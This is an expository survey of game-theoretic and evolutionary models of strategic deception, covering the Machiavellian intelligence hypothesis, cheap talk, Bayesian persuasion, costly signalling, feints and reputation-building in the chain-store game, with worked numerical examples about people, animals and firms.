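# Models of strategic deception and mutual prediction, and whether social intelligence has a ceiling

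## The problem and the argument for unlimited growth

Strategic deception is behavior by which one agent profits from another's false belief. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study it with models in which agents (people, animals, firms or programs) try to predict one another and act on their predictions. When their interests conflict, each agent wants to predict the others well and wants them to predict it badly. For example, a goalkeeper facing a penalty wants to know which way the ball will go, while the kicker wants the goalkeeper to expect the wrong direction.

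An old argument about the origin of intelligence holds that social intelligence should grow without limit. If cleverness is useful because it helps outwit others, and the others keep getting cleverer, then no amount of cleverness is ever enough. Whether the argument works depends on the drawbacks of cleverness and on what "without limit" means. Settling either point requires some vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on the choices of others.

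### Hide and seek

In a game, each player chooses a strategy, which is a complete plan of what to do. Together, the strategies determine each player's payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player or, in an evolutionary model, how well that player reproduces.

The simplest game of mutual prediction is matching pennies. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Hide and seek is the same game if the hider picks one of two places and the seeker has time to search only one.

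| | Seeker looks left | Seeker looks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Hider goes left** | hider −1, seeker +1 | hider +1, seeker −1 |
| **Hider goes right** | hider +1, seeker −1 | hider −1, seeker +1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add to zero, so one player's gain equals the other's loss. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game.

A best reply is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. Suppose the hider always goes left. The seeker's best reply is to look left. The hider then does best by going right, the seeker by looking right, and the hider by going left again, so the cycle repeats every four steps. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in every cell one of the players would have done better by choosing the other side.

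The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the hider goes left with probability *p*. Looking left then earns the seeker *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, and looking right earns 1 − 2*p*. The seeker does better by looking left if *p* is above ½ and by looking right if it is below. Both choices average zero only when *p* = ½, so only then can the seeker not exploit the hider's strategy. The same calculation applies to the hider when the seeker mixes. The game therefore has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each side with probability ½ and each expects zero.

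Tossing the coin also guarantees a player that zero against any opponent, however clever. This guaranteed payoff is called the player's security level. But a seeker who tosses a coin earns zero on average even against a hider who always hides on the left. To earn more, the seeker has to predict the hider and act on the prediction, which creates habits that a cleverer hider can predict in turn.

In *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) stresses that equilibrium combines rational choice with a much stronger assumption, that the players' beliefs about one another are already coordinated. A player who reasons well but doesn't know what the opponent expects may not choose the equilibrium strategy.

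### Lying, deception and manipulation

Players in hide and seek don't communicate. When players can talk or leave tracks for others to read, they can try to shape an opponent's prediction as well as escape it. Everyday words for shaping predictions don't distinguish between several different acts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending them to believe it. Deception is acting so that another agent forms or keeps a false belief that benefits the deceiver. Many philosophers would add that the deceiver must intend this. Evolutionary models don't require intent, because a strategy can spread by exploiting false beliefs whether or not anyone intends them.

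A person can deceive someone by saying only true things. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks." This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that the two have not met, Mary has deceived him. Philosophers call such a statement a palter.

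A lie also doesn't have to deceive anyone. Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today. Nicole doesn't believe her, but Sophie has still lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", and "lie" is not.

A feint can deceive without words. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary. In Crawford's simplified telling (he admits that the history was much more complex), the Germans overdefended Calais and the Allies landed in Normandy. He calls the dummy army literally a lie because its meaning was so obvious. It was deception by any definition, but the philosophers' definition of a lie excludes it because nobody made a statement.

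Another of his examples, from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, shows that a true signal can deceive. The fleeing general Cao Cao must choose between an easy road and a difficult one. His pursuer Kongming lies in ambush on the difficult road and lights campfires there, in plain sight. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, rides towards them and is caught. The deception worked because Kongming correctly predicted that Cao Cao would read a true signal as a lie.

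Sobel (2019) formalizes the same distinction in *Lying and Deception in Games*, using a model in which a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver does not. A message with an accepted meaning is a lie if that meaning excludes the true state, so identifying a lie requires no knowledge of the receiver. A message is deceptive if, according to the sender's model of the receiver, it leads to beliefs further from the truth than some other message the sender could have sent. A receiver who ignores all messages therefore cannot be deceived by them, even if the sender lies.

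Manipulation is broader than either. It means steering another agent's choice by shaping its beliefs or expectations, whether or not anything false is said. For example, a seller who hurries a buyer by truthfully mentioning that another buyer is coming at noon manipulates without deceiving.

Biologists often draw these distinctions more loosely. In *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) describe animals that strategically make others more uncertain, and they count this as deception when it leads a rival to act in a way that benefits the deceiver. But a rival can be uncertain without being mistaken. If a hider picks between two places by tossing a fair coin, a seeker can correctly believe the chances are even and still find the hider only half the time. The hider has not deceived the seeker, who has no false belief. To make the seeker expect the wrong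 place, the hider needs some understanding of how the seeker thinks.

### Where the growth argument comes from

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behavior. The claim that competition drove the growth of this ability comes from research on apes and monkeys.

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, began by asking why apes in the laboratory can solve problems far harder than any he had heard of them solving in the wild, when natural selection should remove capacity that an animal does not use. The gorillas he had watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food, few predators and very little to do. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying an older animal, and Humphrey guessed that most of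 the practical problems of primate life can be solved by learning of this kind. Practical problems also have a ceiling. "Even Einstein could not get better than 100% at O-level," he wrote, referring to the exam that English pupils then took at about sixteen.

Humphrey proposed that apes needed their intellect to deal with one another. A social animal has to work out what others will do while they work out what it will do. The evidence is ambiguous, and the animal's own actions keep changing it. He compared this to chess, where a player looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies and cannot win by knowing facts alone. The most important step for the growth argument is that the animal's adversaries belong to its own breeding community. If wit is heritable and brings social success, and social success brings offspring, then any trait that helps an individual outwit its fellows spreads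 to the next generation of those fellows. Humphrey called the result an evolutionary "ratchet". In a postscript, he credited Alison Jolly's 1966 paper on lemurs with anticipating several of his points.

The idea got its lasting name from *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a collection of papers edited by Byrne and Whiten (1988). In the description booksellers use for the book, the need to outwit colleagues sets off an evolutionary "spiralling". In their preface, quoted in The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, the editors foresaw complaints that the title dwells on the nastier side of primate life. They later conceded that the book contained no single clear definition of the hypothesis. In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, Byrne (2018) described it as a claim about the complexities of living in a group, where success takes a balance of cooperation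 and competition, and deceit is only part of that. But according to Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, tactical deception had become the hypothesis's defining criterion. The wider social intelligence hypothesis remains influential and disputed, and Hahn and colleagues call the evidence for it, much of it from brain sizes, rather mixed.

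Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, explain that the Machiavellian hypothesis rests on a difference between decision problems and strategic situations. Being smart has a fixed benefit in a decision problem, which one agent faces alone, but in a strategic situation it may matter to be smarter than the opponent.

Fishing for termites is a decision problem. A chimpanzee that knows how to do it gets termites whether or not its neighbours know how, and once it has nearly all the termites there are, being cleverer doesn't help. Hide and seek is a contest. A seeker who knows the hider's habit beats a hider who follows it, but loses to one who has foreseen the search. Let *s* be a player's skill and *t* the opponent's. In the decision problem, the reward depends only on *s* and levels off once the problem is solved. In the purest kind of contest, the reward depends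 on the difference *s* − *t*. If both skills rise by the same amount, the difference doesn't change, so the players gain nothing and each has as much reason as before to get ahead.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument for unlimited growth runs as follows.

1. Success depends on relative skill at prediction: a player gains by predicting opponents better than they predict that player.
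2. Opponents improve too.
3. Each improvement raises the reward for the next.
4. Nothing stops the sequence.

Therefore social intelligence grows without bound.

The first premise is safest where interests are opposed, but few social relationships are zero-sum. Humphrey himself thought the chess comparison was incomplete, because a chess player plays only to win, while social animals temper their selfishness with what he called sympathy, the tendency to partly adopt a partner's goals. Hahn and colleagues point to pairs of animals that breed only with each other and so share nearly all their reproductive interests. Each partner may then do best by being as predictable as possible, which reduces the need for cleverness. The premise can fail even in a zero-sum game, since a seeker's skill makes no difference if the hider chooses between two places by tossing a fair coin.

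Humphrey's ratchet needs almost no extra assumption to support the second premise, because rivals who draw on one gene pool inherit one another's advantages. When the two sides are separate populations, such as deceivers and the agents who try to detect them, there is no guarantee that one side's advantages will spread to the other, so the modeller has to specify how each side improves and how fast.

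The third premise is that each side's improvement raises the other side's reward for improving, which makes the contest an arms race. Not every contest works this way. Suppose that the cleverer of two players takes a prize of 1, that equals get ½ each, and that both players start at level 3 on some scale of skill. One of them moves up to level 4 and takes the whole prize. Before her move, her rival would have gained ½ by jumping to level 5. After it, the same jump gains him 1. But moving to level 4 gains him ½ in either case. Her improvement has raised his reward for overtaking her but not his reward for catching up. The result would change again if the prize varied differently with the gap in skill. The argument could perhaps survive on the weaker premise that the reward for improving never runs out, but it would then depend on how much effort and other resources improvement takes.

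The fourth premise is the weak one, and Humphrey, who described the ratchet, did not accept it. He expected the process to run until either physiology allowed no more intelligence or intelligence became a burden. He thought the burden was the likelier limit, because at some point the time that animals need to settle a social "argument" becomes insupportable. He reckoned that an animal that socialises all morning has to be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. Heller and Mohlin likewise reduce a player's payoff for every increase in cognitive sophistication. In the example above, if each player loses 0.1 per level, two equals at level 3 keep 0.2 each and two equals at level 5 keep nothing, although neither has become any better at beating the other. Dunbar and Shultz add that animals that exploit their companions give them a reason to leave, so Machiavellian conduct is likely to break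 up the group in which it is advantageous, unless some strong pressure holds the members together.

None of this refutes the argument, because costs may be small or may fall as skill grows, and the prize may exceed them for a very long time. But it does mean that premise 4 doesn't follow from the first three and has to be shown for each model.

### Three senses of "without bound"

The conclusion is ambiguous as well. Depth of reasoning is the number of times an agent nests "I think that you think that I think", and modellers write it as level *k*. With that, "social intelligence grows without bound" can mean any of the following:

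- **(a)** Every finite depth of reasoning has a better reply. Whatever level an opponent reasons at, some strategy beats it.
- **(b)** No population settles at a finite level. Whatever depths its members reason at, newcomers with another depth can displace them.
- **(c)** Capability itself keeps rising, past any level one cares to name.

Sense (a) concerns replies within a game. Sense (b) concerns what happens over time to a population whose members bear the drawbacks of their own cleverness. In this sense, no such population is evolutionarily stable, meaning safe from displacement by a small group of newcomers with another strategy. Sense (c) concerns what the agents can do.

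The first does not imply the others. In the case of (b), a better reply may exist but not be worth the extra thinking it requires. For rock-paper-scissors, Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population in which players of different cognitive levels coexist. The cleverer players beat the less clever ones, but the payoff they lose by maintaining greater cognitive ability offsets their winnings.

Hide and seek shows why (a) does not imply (c) either. A hider who reasons one step further than the seeker has a winning reply, as does a seeker who reasons one step further than that, and so on without limit. But there are only two places to hide, so reasoning further doesn't give a player any new actions. The replies repeat every four steps, and a player who reasons a hundred steps deep makes a choice that a player who doesn't reason at all might make by habit.

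Sense (b) does not imply (c) either, because a population can cycle forever without exceeding the highest level it reached in the first cycle. This happens when clever strategies displace simple ones and are then displaced by simple ones that use fewer resources. Even endless improvement in capability is not enough for (c). If each gain is half the size of the one before, the gains continue forever, but their sum stays below twice the first.

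## False messages between rational players

The growth argument assumes that a clever player can profit by misleading a less clever one. Economists have worked out how much the deceiver can still profit when the victim is rational and knows how the deceiver behaves. Such a victim will still sometimes be wrong, but nobody can make them wrong on average, which limits how much a player can gain by sending false messages.

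### The sender and the receiver

In a sender-receiver game, only the sender knows the state of the world. The sender sends a message, the receiver responds with an action, and both players' payoffs depend on the state and the action. If messages aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs, economists call them cheap talk.

Suppose a seller knows whether a used car is sound. Before hearing any message, the buyer assigns a probability of 0.6 to the car being sound. This probability is called her prior. She gains 1 by buying a sound car, loses 1 by buying a faulty one and gets 0 if she walks away. The seller gets 1 if she buys and 0 if she doesn't.

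Now suppose that sellers of sound cars always say "sound", and that half the sellers of faulty cars say so too. A buyer who knows these habits can update her belief with Bayes' rule. She takes the probability that a car is sound and its seller says so, and divides it by the probability of hearing "sound" at all:

P(sound | "sound") = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

Buying then earns her 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, so she buys. If she hears "faulty", she doesn't buy. This can't last, because the sellers who admitted a fault would have done better to say "sound". Once every seller says "sound", her belief stays at its initial 0.6 and she buys, as she would have without the message.

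In an equilibrium of such a game, the receiver's beliefs must also follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule. So although the buyer doesn't know the state, she knows what each kind of seller would say. Here she learns nothing useful from the seller's message, because he wants her to take the same action whatever the state.

### Why bias makes messages vague

Most senders and receivers have interests that differ only partly. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much such a sender can tell a receiver. For example, suppose an adviser knows how much money a project needs and an official decides how much to give it. The need, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The official chooses an amount *y* and loses (*y* − θ)², so he wants to match the need. The adviser loses (*y* − θ − *b*)², so she wants him to give *b* more than the project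 needs. In this example, the bias *b* is 0.05.

The adviser can't credibly report exact figures. If the official believed them, an adviser who saw a need of 0.40 would report 0.45. An official who knew this would subtract 0.05, so the adviser would report 0.50, and the official would have to subtract more.

Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender instead divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself stands.)

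The size of the intervals follows from the adviser's temptation at each boundary. Call the cut-offs *a*₀ = 0, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on up to *a*ₙ = 1, where *n* is the number of intervals. An official who learns only that the need lies between two cut-offs does best by choosing the midpoint. An adviser whose state falls exactly on a cut-off *a*ᵢ must be indifferent between the messages for the intervals on either side, or else advisers with states just beside it would switch messages. So her ideal amount, *a*ᵢ + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

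*a*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [(*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ)/2 + (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to

*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. Together the *n* intervals have to fill the range from 0 to 1, which gives

*n* *a*₁ + 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* = 1

With *n* intervals, the first has a positive length only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is below 1. With *b* = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three distinct messages. The first cut-off is (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the second is about 0.47.

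| Message | True need | Official gives |
|---|---|---|
| "low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "middle" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "high" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

An adviser who sees a need of 0.40 would like the official to give 0.45. If she says "middle", he gives 0.30, which is 0.15 too little for her. If she says "high", he gives 0.73, which is 0.28 too much. She would like to exaggerate slightly, but with only three messages she can't, so she tells the truth. The intervals get longer towards the top because she is always tempted to claim more.

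The adviser can communicate more precisely when her bias is smaller. She can use ten messages when *b* = 0.005, but can convey nothing when *b* is 0.25 or more. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which her messages are unrelated to the state and the official ignores them.

The vagueness hurts both players. The official's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if he had no message and zero if he knew the state. The adviser's average loss is about 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if she could report exact figures and the official believed them, so she would be better off if she were unable to lie. Sobel notes that the same holds across a broad class of these games.

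None of the messages in the table is false. Sobel shows that any equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel game can be read as one in which the sender tells the truth but not all of it. The same equilibrium can also be written with lies. If advisers always said "high" for low needs and "low" for high ones, and officials knew it, every such message would be a lie, but officials would act exactly as before. Bias limits how much information gets through, and convention determines whether the words are literally true.

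### The limit on persuasion

The buyer in the earlier example knew that half the sellers of faulty cars say "sound". She hears "sound" 80% of the time, and then believes with probability 0.75 that the car is sound. She hears "faulty" the other 20% of the time, and then believes this with probability 0. Her average belief is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, which equals her prior. The average equals the prior for any set of messages, because Bayes' rule only divides the original probability among them. If some messages raise her belief, others must lower it enough to keep the average the same.

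The buyer's beliefs about what each message implies are also correct. She expects 75% of the cars whose sellers say "sound" to be sound, and 75% of them are, so she has already allowed for sometimes buying a faulty one.

A sender can still do surprisingly well against such a receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge who both believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts if her belief in guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

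If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he finds out everything, she convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. His best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones, so the probability of a "guilty" result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants with that result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation.

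No scheme can raise the conviction rate above 60%. The judge convicts only when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and her beliefs must average 0.3. If she convicts a share *c* of the time, 0.5 × *c* cannot exceed 0.3, so *c* is at most 0.6. A judge who insisted on 0.9 would convict at most a third of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with this power gains at least as much as the same sender could in any other communication game with the same receiver, including one where the sender can lie. This matters a lot for the growth argument because the limit depends only on the judge's prior and her standard of proof, so more ingenuity doesn't raise it.

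The prosecutor doesn't lie. He can influence the judge because he commits to a disclosure rule before he knows the result. If he could announce any result he liked, he would announce "guilty" every time, so the judge would learn nothing and always acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare his position to that of drug companies that must register the design of a trial before enrolling patients. The investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate overall. She decides correctly 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

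In a later review, Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behavior by providing information and restricts the theory to receivers who understand how that information arises. The prosecutor manipulates the judge without saying anything false.

### When a lie deceives

Sobel's formal definitions show how deception can occur even when the receiver is right on average. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state θ. A message is the whole truth if its meaning includes only θ.

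For deception, write μ(·|*m*) for the probabilities the receiver gives to the various states after a message *m*. The message is deceptive in state θ if the sender could have sent another message *n*, after which the receiver would have thought θ possible, such that

μ(·|*m*) = *p* μ(·|*n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ

where *p* is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that gives θ no probability at all. In other words, *m* leaves the receiver with the beliefs that *n* would have produced, diluted with belief in something false. If a seller of a faulty car says "sound", the buyer gives "faulty" a probability of 0.25. If he had said "faulty", she would have given it 1. The equation holds with *p* = 0.25 and with ρ as certainty that the car is sound. So the seller deceives her, although 0.75 is exactly what she should believe given what she heard.

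This half-honest selling could not last in the car game, but a risk of exposure can sustain it. Sobel describes an example by Kristóf Madarász in which the sender earns *B* by claiming that the state is good and pays a larger penalty *P* if the receiver checks and finds that it is bad. Receivers differ in how much checking costs them. In equilibrium, senders with bad news lie some of the time, and receivers with low checking costs check. A sender with bad news will mix lies and truth only if a lie earns nothing on average, so receivers must check "good" claims with probability *B*/*P*. If the penalty is four times the gain, they check one claim in four. The lies deceive some receivers even though everyone's expectations are correct.

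Sobel separates deception from damage, which occurs when a different message would have led the receiver to a better action. Suppose the adviser sees a need of 0.48 and says "high". The official gives 0.73, but he would have given 0.30, which is closer to the need, if she had said "middle". Her message harms him even though it is true and no other message would have made him think 0.48 more likely. This happens whenever the need is within 0.05 above either of the two cut-offs, which is a tenth of all cases. The official knows this happens, but he still does better on average than if he ignored her.

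Sobel defines a bluff as a deceptive act that the sender would not choose if the receiver knew the truth. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand is bluffing. Her opponents know that some large bets are bluffs and sometimes fold anyway, because many large bets come from strong hands.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, use "deception" more narrowly, only for false beliefs that clash with the sender's actual strategy. They conclude that traditional equilibrium analysis leaves no room for it. Both uses are reasonable but need separate names, so this report calls deception "systematic" if the receiver's beliefs are wrong on average across the times they get the same message. Bluffing in poker is not systematic. If the growth argument needs a cleverer sender to keep profiting from other players' mistakes, systematic deception is the relevant kind.

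### Messages that cost something

Charging for messages changes how much information gets through, but it doesn't by itself produce systematic deception. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) divides most earlier theories of direct communication into two groups. Either agents can withhold information but not lie, as with the prosecutor's verified results, or they can say anything without penalty. Models with lying costs fall in between, because agents can lie but may risk punishment or simply dislike lying.

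Suppose the adviser reports on a scale with no upper end and loses an extra *k*(*m* − θ)² for reporting *m* when the truth is θ. If the official expects every report to be too high by *c*, he subtracts *c*. When she exaggerates by *c*, raising her report slightly gains her 2*b* per unit of increase because the official gives more, but it also adds 2*kc* per unit to her penalty for lying. These are equal when *c* = *b*/*k*. With *b* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.5, she exaggerates by 0.1 and he subtracts 0.1, so he always learns the exact truth even though every report is false. If *k* is halved, she exaggerates by 0.2 and he subtracts 0.2, which leaves his knowledge and action unchanged.

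Sobel describes a model of this kind by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, and adds that the same exaggeration deceives any receivers who take reports literally. On a scale that stops at 1, advisers with high needs have no larger claims left to make. Kartik (2003) found in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that as the costs of misreporting shrink, a model with both free and costly messages comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

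Costly signals rely on costing some senders more than others. In Michael Spence's model of the job market (1973), education reveals ability because it costs able people less. Suppose employers pay 200 to workers they believe to be able and 100 to others, and a year of education costs able workers 40 and less able ones 80. One year doesn't reveal ability, because a less able worker would pay 80 to gain 100. Two years cost a less able worker 160 and an able one 80, so only able workers study that long. Employers then know who is able, so there is no deception. But able workers keep only 120 after paying for their education, and they would keep all 200 if employers could see their ability.

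The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals advertise their quality in much the same way, with handicaps, such as extravagant tails, that weaker animals can't sustain. In 1990, Alan Grafen used a mathematical model to show that honest signals of this kind can be evolutionarily stable. In both settings, receivers need little insight into the sender's mind, because faking the signal would harm a low-quality sender more than it would help.

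Troops used in a feint to mislead the enemy can't join the main attack. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee model an attacker who knows which of two fronts is more valuable and divides resources between them. The defender sees a noisy signal of that division and then allocates its defenses. If the signal reveals little, the attacker always puts more into attack than into misdirection. If it reveals a lot, the attacker feints only some of the time, but uses more than half of its resources when it does.

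A rational defender can't ignore the scouts' reports. If the defender did, the attacker would stop feinting and put everything into the real target, which would make the reports informative again. So feints continue in equilibrium, and the defender sometimes guards the wrong front. By Sobel's definitions this is deception but not lying, because troop movements have no accepted meaning. The deception is not systematic either, because the defender already allows for how often the attacker feints.

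### Receivers who misjudge the sender

A model can produce systematic deception only if it lets someone be wrong about how other people behave. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2001) observes that standard methods have trouble explaining lies between competitors because they assume rational expectations, meaning that players' predictions are right on average. The resulting model, published in 2003, deals with lies about intentions. Before a zero-sum game, one player announces what he is about to do.

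The Normandy landings show the difficulty. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* gives these payoffs, deliberately stretched to make the structure clear:

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | Allies −1, Germans +1 | Allies +2, Germans −2 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | Allies +1, Germans −1 | Allies −1, Germans +1 |

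In equilibrium the Allies attack Calais with probability 2/5, the Germans defend it with probability 3/5, and the Allies' average payoff is 0.2. An announcement doesn't change this, because rational Germans ignore it. If it persuaded them to favor one place, the Allies would attack the other.

Crawford adds players with fixed habits: senders who always tell the truth, senders who always lie, receivers who believe what they hear, and receivers who believe the opposite. Sophisticated players know that these types exist and choose best replies to the whole mixture. A receiver who believes announcements isn't necessarily foolish, because many senders may be honest. Level-k models offer one explanation of where these habits come from.

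A simplified version shows how many credulous people a liar needs. Suppose a share *v* of German commanders defend whatever place the Allies name, and the rest are sophisticated. With these payoffs, the best lie is to announce Normandy and attack Calais, the reverse of what the Allies did in 1944. If *v* is at most 0.4, the sophisticated commanders can defend Calais often enough that its overall chance of being defended is still 3/5. The Allies still earn only 0.2, and the credulous commanders do no worse than the others. If *v* is above 0.4, there are too few sophisticated commanders to do this. The Allies attack Calais every time and earn 2*v* − (1 − *v*), which is 0.8 when *v* = 0.6.

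This fits Crawford's general result that sophisticated players stop randomizing when they are rare. They become predictable to each other, but this hardly matters because there are so many credulous players to exploit. The result also means that a few gullible receivers are not enough to make lying worthwhile. In the example, the lie earns the sender nothing extra until more than two in five commanders believe it.

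Credulity like this should fade if receivers keep records, since a commander who has seen enough announcements will notice how often they are false. Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, describe a mistake that persists even with good records. Their receivers have correct but coarse knowledge of the opponent's strategy, and they adopt the simplest theory that fits what they know.

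In one of their examples, two players play this zero-sum game twice. Each number is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5 | 3 |
| **Down** | 0 | 7 |

The column player should choose Right only if the probability of Up is above 7/9. Half of all row players are simple and always choose Up. The other half are rational, and in the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel construct, they choose Up in the first round and Down in the second. The column player knows that simple opponents always choose Up and that rational ones choose it half the time, but doesn't distinguish between the rounds.

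After seeing Up in the first round, the column player applies Bayes' rule and gets a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 that the opponent is simple. The chance of another Up is then 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, which is above 7/9, so the column player chooses Right. A rational opponent then plays Down and wins 7. But every opponent opens with Up, so the column player learned nothing from the first move, and the chance of another Up was only 1/2. The column player loses 5 on average in the second round by choosing Right, and would have lost 2.5 by choosing Left.

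More observations of the same kind wouldn't help, because the column player's statistics are already accurate. The column player has to consider when rational opponents play Up, as well as how often. Ettinger and Jehiel link the mistake to what social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining people's actions by their character when the situation explains them better.

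There is some evidence that people reason this way. In Ettinger and Jehiel's (2021) *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, senders made a series of statements, one of which, in the key period, mattered more than the rest. Malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied about 25% of the time. This earned more than the other strategies observed, and most receivers who had not yet caught the sender in a lie showed no special caution at the key period. The results didn't match the standard equilibrium but did fit a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely, though that share was estimated by fitting the model, not observed directly.

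The receivers in Madarász's model make a different mistake. They suspect the sender knows how much checking would cost them, when the sender doesn't. When checking is fairly cheap, they expect the low cost to deter lies, so they check too little. When it is more expensive, they expect more lies than they get and check too much. A wrong model of the sender can therefore make people gullible, but it can also make them waste money on checking.

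Systematic deception therefore requires a conflict of interest, a sender who is free to lie, and a receiver who responds to the message but is wrong about how the sender chooses it. In the Normandy example, such receivers must also be common enough that the sophisticated ones can't offset them. For the deception to last, the sender needs either new receivers or receivers who don't learn from their mistakes. In Ettinger and Jehiel's account, receivers fail to learn because they sort their experience into categories that are too broad. Crawford takes credulous players as given.

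## Building and exploiting a reputation

When players meet repeatedly, each can check what the other has said or done before. This should make deception harder, but it also gives a deceiver a reason to behave well for a while. Economists model this by giving each player a type, a private fact that affects how the player behaves, such as whether an adviser is honest or whether a firm likes fighting its rivals. A player's reputation is the probability, based on past behavior, that others assign to the player being a certain type. Players who are not that type can raise the probability by acting as if they were.

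### Bluffing a series of rivals

The standard example is a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. Each competitor, or entrant, decides whether to open a shop, and the incumbent then either tolerates it or starts a price war. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, with *b* between 0 and 1 and *a* above 1:

| | Entrant | Weak incumbent | Tough incumbent |
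|---|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| **Incumbent tolerates entry** | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| **Incumbent fights** | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose everyone knows the incumbent is weak. It won't fight the last entrant, because there is nobody left to deter. The last entrant will therefore enter regardless of what happened before, so the incumbent has no reason to fight the second-to-last entrant either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every entrant comes in. Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because real firms seem to fight early rivals to scare off later ones.

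Kreps and Wilson added the assumption that entrants give a small probability *p* to the incumbent being tough, meaning that it always fights entry. A weak incumbent can now fight to look tough.

An entrant expects to earn *b* minus the probability of a fight, so it enters only if that probability is at most *b*. If the incumbent fights, Bayes' rule raises its reputation from *p* to *p* divided by the probability of a fight, which is at least *p*/*b*. With *b* = 0.5, each fight against a willing entrant at least doubles the reputation, which can happen only a few times before it reaches 1. Kreps and Wilson showed that in the only plausible equilibrium, an entrant stays out if *p* exceeds *b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of entrants left, including itself.

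If *b* is 0.5 and the prior probability that the incumbent is tough is 0.05, every entrant stays out until only four are left, because 0.05 lies between 0.5⁵ (about 0.03) and 0.5⁴ (about 0.06). The first of those four comes in. A weak incumbent then fights with probability 0.37, so the overall probability of a fight, counting tough incumbents, is 0.40. If there is a fight, the incumbent's reputation rises to 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. The next entrant is now indifferent and stays out with probability 1/*a*. A weak incumbent that fights therefore loses 1 and gains *a* with probability 1/*a*. It breaks even on average, so it is willing to randomize. If it ever tolerates an entrant, everyone knows it is weak and all the remaining entrants come in.

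Against twenty entrants, a weak incumbent earns 16*a* on average. It gets *a* in each of the first sixteen towns and breaks even over the last four. Without the entrants' doubt about whether it is weak, it would earn nothing in any town. Even a prior of one in a thousand keeps entrants out as long as ten or more are left, because halving the prior raises the number needed by only one.

The first sixteen entrants don't believe anything false. They think the incumbent is probably weak, and they stay out because a weak incumbent would fight too. In the terms used earlier, the incumbent manipulates them without deceiving them. A weak incumbent deceives someone only if it fights near the end. Even that deception isn't systematic, because one in eight of the incumbents that fight the first willing entrant really is tough.

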